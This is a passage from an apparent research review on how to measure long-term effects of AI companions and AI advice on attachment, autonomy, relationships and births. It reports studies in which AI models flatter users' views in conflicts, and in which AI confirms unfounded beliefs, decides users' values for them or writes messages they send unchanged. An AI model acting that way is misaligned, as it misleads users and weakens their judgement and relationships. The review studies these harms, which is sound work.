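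These accounts show that losing an AI can cause distress, but not how many users suffer or for how long. People who felt fine had little reason to post. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* notes that little empirical research exists on such losses, and most of it concerns companion apps and social robots. When a company announces that it will withdraw a model, researchers already following a group of users could measure their wellbeing, sleep and social contact before the withdrawal, a week after it and several months later, and compare those users with similar people whose model stayed available.

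### When growing attachment is healthy

In many good marriages, excitement also fades as attachment grows, and most couples would be devastated to part. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that their participants' attachment differed because it did not bring the usual rewards. As participants grew sadder about the conversations ending, they felt less understood and connected, and their health did not improve.

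The distinction between liking and wanting is reasonable, but four weeks of short, paid conversations is a poor test of whether a bond with an AI can mature. Most people also showed no gap between the two. The largest group liked the AI more and wanted it more over the month. It is still unclear whether such people gain anything over a year.

Research on human attachment may provide better measures of dependency than research on addiction. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* reports Julian De Freitas's argument that attachment research is the right framework for bonds with chatbots. A secure attachment between people helps them cope with difficulties and go out into the world, and they can tolerate time apart. Researchers can look for the same signs in people attached to an AI, although a company can change or withdraw the AI without asking the user.

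A planned week without the app would be a useful test for the nurse. If he misses his character but sleeps and works as usual, and enjoys coming back, he is probably attached rather than dependent. If he goes back to the app on the second night and gets little pleasure from the conversation, dependency is more likely. A miserable week would be harder to interpret, because he might be craving the app or might have had nobody else to talk to. Researchers would need to know which before advising him to give it up.

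## Measuring autonomy and the effects of advice

Autonomy is a person's capacity to form, examine and act on their own judgements and goals. Advice from an AI system can strengthen or weaken it. An accountant who has spent a year asking her AI assistant about her promotion and her marriage may now understand her choices better than she would have alone, or she may have stopped making up her own mind. In either case, she might say that the advice was good and that she usually followed it.

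### What to measure

| Aspect | Example of a measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Felt autonomy and competence | Whether the person feels free to make their own choices and able to carry them out | Influence they haven't noticed |
| Quality of decisions | Whether they would decide the same way again six months later | Sound decisions that turned out badly through bad luck |
| Regret | Whether they wish they had ignored the advice | Mistakes they never discover |
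| Willingness to hear other views | Whether they can fairly describe the other side of a dispute | Whether they listen during a real argument |
| Skill without the AI | How well they draft a difficult letter unaided | Whether they still need the skill |
| Range of advisers | Whom they consulted about their last three decisions | How good those advisers were |

Felt autonomy is the easiest of these to measure. In the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, it was slightly higher two weeks after the end of a two-week break from AI. But someone can feel free while repeating an opinion they picked up from a chatbot, so researchers also need measures that don't rely on the person noticing the influence.

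Researchers can record a person's priorities before she asks for advice. Suppose the accountant divides 100 points between the things she wants from a job: 50 for evenings at home, 30 for pay and 20 for interesting work. She then scores each job from 0 to 10 on each. The new job gets 3, 9 and 8, and her present job gets 8, 5 and 5. Weighted by her points, the new job scores 5.8 and her present job 6.5. If she takes the promotion after the AI tells her she deserves it, researchers have a reason to ask why. She may have learnt that she could do the new job from home, which would make her choice better informed, or the praise may have swayed her.

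Losing a skill does not always reduce autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. The accountant may lose little by forgetting how to lay out a business letter, but if she can no longer work out what she wants to say to her husband, she has lost something she needs to act on her own judgement.

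### Following advice is not the same as benefiting from it

When someone follows advice, it shows that the advice influenced them, but not whether the advice was good. A person who considers a suggestion carefully and rejects it may have learnt more than one who accepts it. Satisfaction ratings are also a weak measure, because people often rate advice before acting on it.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested both measures against later wellbeing. Most of the researchers were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The team recruited 2,302 UK adults, most of whom talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants answered a follow-up survey two to three weeks later.

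By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice. That figure is less striking given that 59.5% of the control group, who had discussed hobbies, also said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice, and the rate stayed above 60% when the advice had high stakes.

Following advice did not improve wellbeing for the group as a whole. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of wellbeing than people who had discussed hobbies (by 0.09, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.15). At follow-up the difference was 0.02, and the interval included zero. The two groups were equally likely to say the advice had made them feel better.

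Within each group, people who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, and this pattern was slightly stronger in the hobby group. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that a company's advice works, though a company could present it that way. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better afterwards. People who think the researchers expect good news may also report that they followed the advice and feel better.

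The researchers also varied how much the chatbot knew about each participant. Giving it the participant's background and survey answers raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. At follow-up, these participants had slightly better wellbeing than those who got advice without that information, but no better than those who chatted about hobbies.

Since everybody talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. It also relied on people's own accounts of what they had done, and a single conversation is weak evidence about the effects of a year of them. The trial doesn't show that AI advice is safe without precautions, because the team added a filter that blocked potentially harmful replies. Without the filter, 22 participants would have received at least one such reply. The trial also didn't measure whether people made better decisions,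 which can happen without any change in wellbeing.

### Sycophantic advice about conflicts

The accountant's questions about her husband carry a particular risk because the AI hears only her side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how sycophantic replies affect people's judgement of such conflicts. The researchers randomly assigned 800 US adults to a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI, then asked them to recall a real dispute and discuss it with the AI in a short live chat.

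People who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about 25% more "in the right". They were about 10% less willing to apologise, take the first step or change their behaviour, a difference of half a point on a seven-point scale. The effects were larger in two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. Sycophantic replies raised their sense of being right by 62% and 43%, and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 28% and 21%. These effects were not detectably weaker when the reply sounded less human or when people were told it came from an AI.

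People were nonetheless more satisfied with the sycophantic AI. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated the quality of its replies about 9% higher. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic AI may have changed people's judgement because it was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

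Refusing to apologise isn't always a mistake. In the live chats nobody knew who had been at fault, and a participant whose partner had bullied them might have been right to stand firm. The experiment also measured intentions straight after one conversation. A stronger test would ask each person in the dispute a few weeks later whether they had made up and whether the outcome was fair. Myra Cheng told Stanford (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations in the longer term, but the experiments did not test for this.

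Cheng and colleagues also compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often on average. On posts where Reddit users had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University responded in a letter to *Science*, which Simanaitis (2026) quotes. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. The imperfect baseline affects the 49% figure more than the experiments, which compared one AI with another.

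The experiments' results also depend on what the sycophantic reply is compared with. In the imagined conflicts, the non-sycophantic reply agreed with Reddit users that the person was in the wrong, so the difference between the groups could come from the harm of hearing praise, the benefit of hearing criticism, or both.

### Three weeks of sycophantic advice

Comparing a sycophantic AI with a neutral one comes closer to isolating the effect of affirmation. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did this in a series of studies with 3,075 US adults. The sycophantic chatbot actively supported people's views, while the neutral one offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. A second step removed any remaining affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies.

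The team first asked 228 people what support they wanted when they had a problem. People wanted understanding and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical advice about equally from both. When another 391 people discussed a problem with one of the chatbots, the sycophantic one scored higher on understanding (by 0.54 SD) and recognition (by 0.73 SD), but the two did not differ detectably in practical advice. Sycophancy therefore added the kinds of support that people mainly look for in friends and family.

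Another 592 people first named the friend, partner or relative they would normally ask for advice. After talking to the sycophantic AI, they expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (0.18 SD) and felt less need to discuss the problem further (0.26 SD). The accountant might feel the same way after an hour of sympathetic replies, and never ring the friend who would have told her to apologise.

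In the main three-week trial, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI that questioned their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics involving doubtful plans, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm, so everyday conversations might show smaller effects.

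| Outcome | Type of test | Sycophantic AI compared with neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI for advice | Primary | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) |
| Feeling understood by other people | Primary | No detectable difference |
| Intellectual humility | Primary | No detectable difference |
| Rating oneself above the average person | Primary | No detectable difference |
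| Satisfaction with social interactions | Exploratory | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (0.20 SD lower) |
| Time spent with others | Not primary | No detectable difference |

By the end of the trial, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to people close to them. This difference appeared early and lasted throughout, so the trial does not show people growing more distant from their friends each week. The first survey asked about AI chatbots in general, while later ones asked about the participant's own chatbot, so it is also hard to tell how much anyone's preference changed.

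The drop in social satisfaction is the most worrying result, but it is also one of the less certain. The researchers listed it in advance as an exploratory measure rather than a main test, and another team should replicate it before anyone relies on it. People in the sycophantic group saw other people as much as before but enjoyed it slightly less. A mediation analysis linked the drop to how understood participants felt by the AI compared with humans. Participants with the neutral AI felt 0.56 points more understood by humans than by the AI, but the gap was only 0.13 points for those with the sycophantic AI. However, the sycophantic group did not feel detectably less understood by other people than the neutral group did.

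The results for willingness to hear other views are more reassuring. Intellectual humility did not change over the three weeks. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not lead people to blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral AI did. These results don't contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, who asked different questions, but they suggest that part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from criticism by the other AI in their study.

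Asking people which AI they want does not protect them from sycophancy. When another 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. In exploratory analyses, those who chose it were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. These people had exchanged only a few messages with each AI. Asking participants in the three-week trial to choose at the end, after living with the advice, would be more informative.

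All this advice came from a 2024 version of GPT-4o with no memory of earlier conversations. The effects were small and did not seem stronger among people with weak social ties.

### Repeated use and personalisation

An AI assistant that remembers what a user has said about their marriage might influence them more than one that starts afresh each time. To test this, researchers have to separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of talking to any AI every day. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tried to do this at Google DeepMind with 992 people, who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days.

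The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. The first received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, the second received a profile based on a long survey about the person's life, and the third received no personal information. Changes seen with all three chatbots may come from repeated use, while differences between the three groups come from how the researchers set up personalisation.

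| Outcome | Change over five days with all chatbots | Effect of personalisation | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the AI | Rose | None detectable | Preregistered |
| Perceived competence and usefulness | Rose | None detectable | Exploratory |
| Willingness to take its advice | Rose | Lower on the first day | Exploratory |
| Personal details shared | Rose | Rose faster with memory | Exploratory |
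| Comfort asking experts for advice | Fell without personalisation or with memory | Higher with the survey profile | Preregistered |
| Regret about what people had shared or decided | Measured only at the end | None detectable | Preregistered |
| Accepting impossible suggestions | Measured only at the end | None detectable | Preregistered |

Repeated use was associated with more of these changes than personalisation was. Closeness ratings started at an average of about 4.2 and rose by 0.15 points a day, or about 0.6 points between the first and fifth conversations. By the end, people also found it more acceptable to seek friendship from chatbots and tell them intimate things. But the trial had no comparison group without an AI, so it can't prove the conversations caused these changes. Answering questions about relationships for five days might have had some effect on its own.

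On the first day, people were less willing to take advice from the chatbot with a memory, even though it had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its instructions on how to personalise may be responsible. The lower uptake therefore can't simply be a reaction to a machine that has too much information about them, although that might explain part of it for the chatbot with the survey profile.

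The most relevant result for autonomy, reported by Akbulut and colleagues, is that people who used the chatbot with a memory or the one without personal information became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. People whose chatbot had the survey profile did not, and they ended up 0.29 SD more comfortable asking experts than people with the unpersonalised chatbot. The difference for friends was similar but could be due to chance. The researchers think a chatbot that draws on a questionnaire may seem more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a person, but they did not test this.

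Personalisation did not detectably change people's general confidence in their ability to cope. But five days is too short to show whether someone has lost a skill, and the researchers chose the topics. The study also differs from the accountant's case, in which the assistant can draw on a year of what she has confided to it.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Trials can't show how often advice undermines autonomy in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues, at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential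 for disempowerment, which an AI model rated from none to severe in each conversation.

The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study, and the examples are invented.

| Category | Example | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms, without evidence, that the accountant's husband is hiding money | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The AI decides for her whether her career matters more than her marriage | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
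| Action distortion | The AI writes her messages to him, and she sends them unchanged | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The paper found a moderate or severe risk to users' autonomy in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. This risk was also more common when users were vulnerable, attached to the AI, reliant on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. Users mostly asked for the advice or judgments they received, with questions such as "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?", and seldom pushed back.

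The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In about 1 in 5,600, a user appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages the AI drafted and later told it "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most of those with false beliefs expressed no regret, because they still held them. Looking for regret can therefore identify some harm, but it misses false beliefs that people are still acting on.

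Thumbs-up ratings had the same weakness. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but stayed above it when they had adopted false beliefs. In the same sample, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say whether the models, the users or the kinds of conversation people chose to rate had changed.

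The rates are rough estimates. The AI model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they missed anyone who regretted the advice later and never told Claude, and they couldn't tell how many different users had worrying conversations. The results cover only Claude, whose users and behaviour may differ from those of other chatbots.

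### How good advice could increase autonomy

People can't choose an option they don't know about, so an AI gives the accountant a new choice if it tells her she could ask for the promotion on a four-day week. Someone with a controlling partner may have nobody but an AI they can safely ask whether the partner's behaviour is normal. Taking advice can also be an autonomous act. Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to someone isn't disempowering unless it leads a person to hold false beliefs, adopt values that aren't their own or act in ways that don't fit their values.

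AI advice can also be good by expert standards. In two studies reported in *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked AI-generated advice on wellbeing above the most popular advice on Reddit, both overall and for effectiveness and warmth. But the experts were judging the text of the advice, so the studies can't show what would have happened to someone who took it. The trials described above followed people for longer, but none measured whether people made better decisions.

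A trial could test this directly by recruiting people who face a real decision, such as whether to change jobs or move in with a partner. Researchers would record their priorities and randomly assign them to one of three groups. One group would use an AI that sets out their options and asks what matters to them, another would use an AI that recommends a choice, and the third would rely on the people they normally ask. After six months, the researchers would ask all participants about the decision and any regrets, then give them a new, similar problem to work through without AI.

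The case for AI advice would be strong if people in the first group knew of more options, made choices that better matched their priorities and had fewer regrets than people who relied on their usual advisers. They would also need to have consulted as many other people and handled the new problem at least as well. If they made better decisions with the AI but did worse without it, the advice would have helped them but weakened their own judgement. Researchers should also question the people each decision affects.

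## Measuring effects on couples, marriage and children

People discuss with AI systems whether to look for a partner, stay with one or have a child. An AI partner can also change what someone wants from a human partner. Researchers can measure early signs of these effects within months, but effects on marriages and births take years to appear.

### What to measure, and when

| Outcome | What researchers can record | Time needed |
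|---|---|---|
| Interest in dating | How much a single person wants a human partner | Weeks to months |
| Dates and partnered sex | How often each happened in the past month | Months |
| Relationship quality | Satisfaction, communication and thoughts of leaving, as reported by each partner | Months |
| Intended births | How many children the person wants, and by when | Up to a year |
| Break-ups | Whether the couple are still together | A year or more |
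| Cohabitation and marriage | When the couple moved in together or married | Several years |
| Actual births | How many children the person has, and when | Several years to two decades |

Interviewers for *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of romances with chatbots, asked people whether they still wanted a real-life romance and how likely they thought they were to have one. Researchers could ask such questions every few months in a randomised trial to see whether an AI partner raises or lowers interest in dating.

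Researchers would need far more people to detect a change in marriages than a change in interest in dating. Suppose that 6% of the single people in a trial would normally marry within a year, and that an AI companion cuts this to 5%. Researchers would need about 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 400 per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on interest in dating.

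Following people for longer helps because more of them marry. Researchers can use a panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly over years. *Marriages are happier when partners find each other without intermediaries* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an analysis of one panel, the China Family Panel Studies, using data from 2010 to 2020. Researchers can also use official registers of marriages and births. These cover almost everyone but don't record who uses AI, so researchers would have to link them, with people's consent, to survey answers or usage logs. Marriage registers also leave out couples who live together without marrying.

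Studies of births need the longest follow-up because people can postpone having children without having fewer of them. If a woman has her first child at 34 instead of 30, a study that ends when she is 33 will record her as childless.

### How an AI partner could affect human relationships

An AI partner may meet needs that would otherwise lead someone to look for a human partner. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. One woman had begun taking her troubles to her AI companion first and had lost some interest in talking with her boyfriend. Another, who had never dated, found her AI companion so close to her ideal that she thought she could accept a marriage arranged by her family, even one without love. If she does marry, marriage records will not show this change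 in what she expects from marriage.

Her case also shows how an AI partner can raise expectations beyond what people can meet. One man treated the chatbot Grok as a "perfect model" and noticed people's faults more quickly. Another wished that a human partner could be "a little more obedient", though he knew this was unrealistic. But higher expectations can also protect people. After a romance with a possessive AI character, one woman said she would be more careful to avoid possessive men. A study that only counts relationships would record a loss if she turned such a man down, even though the choice may be good for her.

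Some of the participants thought they had become better partners or friends. A student called her AI relationship "a trial run" and said the AI's pep talks gave her the confidence to make friends at college. Another woman said she learned to tell people when she was upset instead of letting her anger build up. A third said she had become more patient when people lashed out at her, but found it harder to comfort them because she was so used to being comforted. Chen and Hiniker warn against reading these self-reports as causal effects.

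It can be hard to tell whether a relationship with an AI has replaced one with a person. Asiae's *My Ideal Type Who Says What I Want to Hear* describes a 41-year-old Japanese woman who "married" an AI character she had created. She had given up on marriage at 33, seven years before she discovered ChatGPT, so the chatbot can't have caused that decision, although it may have made her less likely to reconsider. The article also reports a survey of 8,200 Japanese adults, in which 16.7% of those who had used AI for personal purposes said they had at times thought they were in love with it, though nearly half of this group said this happened only rarely.

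AI systems can also coach people in human relationships. In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 38% of people who use AI for personal purposes found it at least moderately helpful with romantic or sexual problems, compared with 82% for learning. One respondent, who argued with a boyfriend about how often to have sex, wrote that ChatGPT "validates my feelings with reasoning". This validation may have helped or made a compromise harder. Ibrahim and colleagues found that three weeks of sycophantic advice left people slightly less satisfied with their social interactions, so researchers testing relationship coaching should question both partners.

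AI could also help people meet. *Artificial intelligence and fertility* (Adserà, 2025) cites research showing that online platforms have been the most common way for US couples to meet since 2013. In Germany, highly educated women had higher marriage rates when they met partners online, partly because they could find men with similar views on marriage and gender roles. Better matching might therefore lead to more marriages. But if algorithms increasingly pair people with similar education, those with less education or unstable work may struggle more to find a partner. More marriages would also not necessarily mean happier ones. Hedrih reports that, in the Chinese panel, people who had met their spouse on their own were more satisfied than those who had relied on introductions.

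### Who has a human partner and an AI one

For *Secret Soulmates*, Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,431 US adults aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. They found that 15% often chatted with an AI that acted as a romantic partner, and another 34% had at least tried it. Regular use was somewhat more common among men than women, and among married people (over 17%) than those who were dating.

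The 15% may be too high. Participants answered on a scale from "never" to "often", and the researchers could only estimate that "often" meant at least monthly. They cite a Gallup survey in which 10% of people aged 18 to 28 had used AI as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month, and their own earlier survey, the Wheatley Institute's *Counterfeit Connections*, in which a quarter of people in their twenties reported some regular use. Among all US adults online, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's figures imply that only about 2.4% had used AI for romantic chat in the past six months. The *Secret Soulmates* sample, recruited from online panels, was also unusual. For example, 15% of participants described themselves as completely or mostly homosexual, well above the share in most national surveys.

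Many regular users hid their AI partner from their human partner to some extent. About 30% said their human partner knew nothing, 11% said their partner was somewhat aware, and 14% mostly but not fully aware. The other 45% had apparently told their partner everything. Among those hiding something, 69% said it was important that their partner not find out the full extent, and 52% thought their partner would disapprove. People who post publicly about AI partners seem more open. In the Reddit community studied in *My Boyfriend is AI*, 4.1% of posts described using an AI companion with a human partner's knowledge, while 0.7% described doing so in secret.

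Among regular users, about 63% of men and 53% of women wished their human partner behaved more like the AI. The report's summary gives an overall figure of 50%, while the main text gives 60%. The 50% figure can't be right if it describes the same people, because it is lower than the figure for either sex. Several other percentages also differ between the two, so small differences in this survey deserve little weight.

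### Satisfaction, stability and odds

In a study by Willoughby and colleagues, 9% of participants often both chatted and role-played with an AI partner. The researchers compared them with everyone else, including occasional users. The table shows the probability of reporting a high-quality relationship, adjusted for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance.

| Relationship quality | Everyone else | Most regular users | Difference in odds |
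|---|---|---|---|
| High satisfaction | 49.3% | 56.9% | 36% higher |
| High stability | 42.4% | 28.2% | 46% lower |
| High-quality communication | 82.4% | 73.9% | 40% lower |

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. The odds of good communication are 73.9 to 26.1 (about 2.8 to 1) among the most regular users and 82.4 to 17.6 (about 4.7 to 1) among everyone else. The most regular users' odds are 40% lower, but their probability is only about a tenth lower, at 74% rather than 82%. Willoughby and colleagues describe the difference in odds as a 40% decrease in "likelihood", which many readers would take to mean a fall from 82% to 49%.

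The higher satisfaction among regular users came only from satisfaction with physical intimacy. These users also reported slightly more sex with their human partner, which does not fit the idea that an AI partner simply replaces a human one. Willoughby and colleagues suggest that these users' satisfaction may be "fragile", because an AI lets people feel better after an argument without resolving it. Another explanation is that people with a strong interest in sex seek more of it in every form, which would fit the finding that regular users also masturbated more and watched more pornography.

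The survey can't show whether people in shaky relationships turn to an AI or an AI makes relationships shakier, because it is cross-sectional, meaning that the researchers questioned everyone only once. They also measured stability with just three questions and didn't follow the couples to see who broke up. Willoughby and colleagues acknowledge that the direction is unclear, but one of their headings still makes a causal claim that a cross-sectional survey can't support, that AI partners "decrease the stability of real-life relationships". *The Artificial Maintenance of Relationship Satisfaction*, a master's thesis by co-author Hakala (2026), similarly describes AI companions as "eroding relationship stability".

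The publishers have a declared interest in the subject. The Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University aims to fortify "family, religion, and constitutional government", and the Institute for Family Studies aims to strengthen marriage and family life. The report calls relationships with AI "counterfeit". The publishers' position is a reason for another team to repeat the survey with both members of each couple, and to question them again a year later. It doesn't justify dismissing the data, and the researchers did publish the satisfaction result, which runs against their argument.

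### From intentions to marriages and births

Studies of single people have mostly measured intentions. *Are AI lovers replacing real romantic partners?* (Dolan, 2025) reports a survey of 503 Chinese adults who had been in a romantic relationship with a virtual character in the past year. The researchers recruited them mainly through romance games, so the results may not apply to open-ended chatbots. People who felt closer to the character, and who found the relationship more authentic, were less interested in marrying. Those who felt happy and competent in the relationship had more favourable attitudes to marriage. Players who were more immersed in the game endorsed traditional marriage norms more strongly, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

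These results are consistent with both substitution and practice, but they don't show which effect is larger. Everyone in the survey had a virtual partner, so the researchers couldn't compare them with people who had none. People who were already less interested in marriage may have been more likely to become attached to a virtual character.

Research on having children is even less direct. *From virtual attachments to real-world fertility desires* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 612 players of *Chinese Parents*, a game about raising a child, in which the characters were scripted and did not use AI. Players' absorption in the game was linked to how much they wanted children only indirectly, through their emotional bonds with the characters.

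*Digital Desire*, a 2026 review by Grace, Li and Ajao-Rotimi, covers 32 studies of relationships with AI. Some of the studies reported less motivation to find a human partner, and some users wanted children with their AI partner or described it as pregnant. The reviewers conclude that such changes "may plausibly influence" when people form couples and whether they conceive, but say longitudinal studies are needed to confirm any effect on reproduction. The evidence that users have less partnered sex is mixed at best, since regular users in *Secret Soulmates* reported more of it.

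No published study has yet linked AI companionship to a rise or fall in actual marriages or births. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, another 2026 review, points out that research on romantic AI relies on observational data rather than randomised trials.

### Jobs, income and other causes

Even if births fell as AI companions spread, the companions might not be the cause. Birthrates in many countries had been falling for decades before these products existed. AI can also affect births without anyone forming a relationship with it, and Adserà describes several ways this could happen.

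AI may affect couples and births most through work. Unemployment and insecure contracts tend to reduce births, and the spread of industrial robots in the United States hurt men's job prospects and their chances of marrying. AI could do the same to other workers, while raising the incomes of people whose skills complement it. Women are more likely than men to hold jobs that are highly exposed to AI, but many of those jobs could also benefit from it. AI might give parents more flexible hours or lead employers to expect longer ones. A group of 65 AI experts estimated that machines could take over 39% of the time spent on domestic tasks within a decade, but only 28% of the time spent on caregiving. AI may also improve fertility treatment, mainly for people who can afford it.

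Researchers can mistake the effects of these causes for effects of AI companions. Suppose a 27-year-old loses her first office job to AI, moves back in with her parents, stops dating and starts talking to an AI partner in the evenings. Researchers who survey users and non-users may attribute her childlessness to the AI partner when losing her job was the cause. They should at least record people's work, income and housing before those people start using a companion.

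A randomised trial would deal with this better, but it would still miss effects on the whole dating market. If many single people in a city stop dating because they have AI partners, people in the comparison group will also find it harder to meet someone, so the trial will underestimate the harm.

### Whether to count marriages and births as benefits

Daniel Hess, who advocates higher birthrates, argues in the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?* that AI will probably reduce births by disrupting young people's work and drawing them away from dating. He accepts that matchmaking and household robots could increase births. Governments may share his concern. *China cracks down on chatbot romances as birthrate crisis worsens* (Compton, 2026) discusses China's new rules on AI companions alongside its record-low birthrate, and Fortune's *'I still miss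 him'* (2026) reports many complaints from people who lost their AI partners.

The argument for counting births rests partly on their effect on society. Yuan and colleagues, for example, describe low fertility as a threat to sustainable social development. But an outcome can be good for a country without being good for the user, and a woman who never wanted children isn't worse off because an AI companion didn't change her mind. Researchers who care about population can report births separately instead of adding them to the user's net benefit.

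Another argument is that marriage is good for people, and Willoughby and colleagues cite research linking it to better health, wellbeing and finances. If marriage causes these benefits, a long enough study will detect them through its measures of health and wellbeing, and counting the marriage as well would count the same benefits twice. Someone who holds an objective list theory might reply that family life is valuable in itself. Even then, a count of marriages is a poor measure, because it gives a violent marriage the same weight as a loving one.

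Studies should still measure family formation, because many people want a partner or children and some will lose the chance if they wait too long. A three-year study could record a 38-year-old as content and end before she regrets not having had a child. The fairest approach is to measure whether people achieve the family life they want. The invented cases below show how this differs from counting marriages and births.

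| Wanted at the start | Five years later | Counting marriages and births | Comparing with the person's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partner and two children | Single, no children | Worse | Worse |
| No partner or children | Single, no children | Worse | Goal met |
| To leave a violent husband | Divorced | Worse | Goal met |
| Two children | No children, and no longer wants any | Worse | Depends on why the goal changed |

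Researchers should ask people at the start of a study whether they want a partner, marriage or children, by when, and how much each matters to them. "I don't know" should be an acceptable answer, especially for younger people. Researchers should repeat the questions every year and keep the original answers, because replacing them would hide whether anyone had given up on a goal.

Suppose the nurse wanted a partner when he installed the app and two years later says he doesn't. Asking him why will help, but he may not know whether the app influenced him. In a randomised trial, researchers could check whether more people gave up on finding a partner in the group with the app than in the one without it. If so, they should report that as an effect of the app, even if everyone who gave up says they are happy with the change.

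## Designing a study of long-term effects

The nurse and the company that makes the companion app need different studies, because he wants to know whether the app is good for him and the company wants to know how warm to make the next version.

| Question | Design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does taking up an AI help or harm people? | Randomly assign new users to an AI or an alternative | Many will use it half-heartedly or stop |
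| Which way of building an AI is better for users? | Randomly vary how the AI behaves | Can't show whether any version is better than no AI |
| Would existing users be better off without it? | Randomly assign some of them to stop | Those who depend on it most may refuse to take part |
| How do AI use and people's lives change over the years? | Survey the same panel repeatedly | Something else may change both |
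| How do people who took up AI differ from similar people who didn't? | Match users with non-users in existing records | Researchers can match people only on what the records contain |

Guingrich and Graziano assigned new users to Replika or word games, Kirk and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth, and Zhao and colleagues had existing users stop. Random assignment gives the best evidence of cause, so researchers should use it where they can. Panels and matching are more practical for studying people who have had an AI partner for five years, or outcomes that take a decade to appear. Researchers should interpret those results more cautiously, because other changes in people's lives may explain them.

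Giving someone an AI and taking one away can also produce different results for the same person. If the nurse has let his friendships lapse during two years with the app, two weeks without it won't bring them back. A trial that took it away might suggest that he needs it, even if he would have been better off never installing it.

Whether people want to talk to an AI can also affect the results. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. Among the 944 people analysed, the AI scored clearly higher than the human only with those who had preferred it. An AI model that graded the transcripts rated the chatbot as equally empathetic whether or not people had preferred it,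 so the difference probably lay in how people received its replies. Researchers should therefore ask participants for their preference before assigning them, and report the results separately for each preference.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

A trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI shows how easily readers can mistake a correlation inside a randomised trial for an effect. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the four-week trial, in which talking to ChatGPT about personal matters made people more inclined to confide in AI. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to one of the three kinds of topic, for a total of nine conditions. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use in the 981 people they analysed.

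People who chose to use the chatbot more finished the month lonelier and more dependent, showed more signs of problematic use, and socialised less. The assigned conditions made no significant difference to these outcomes.

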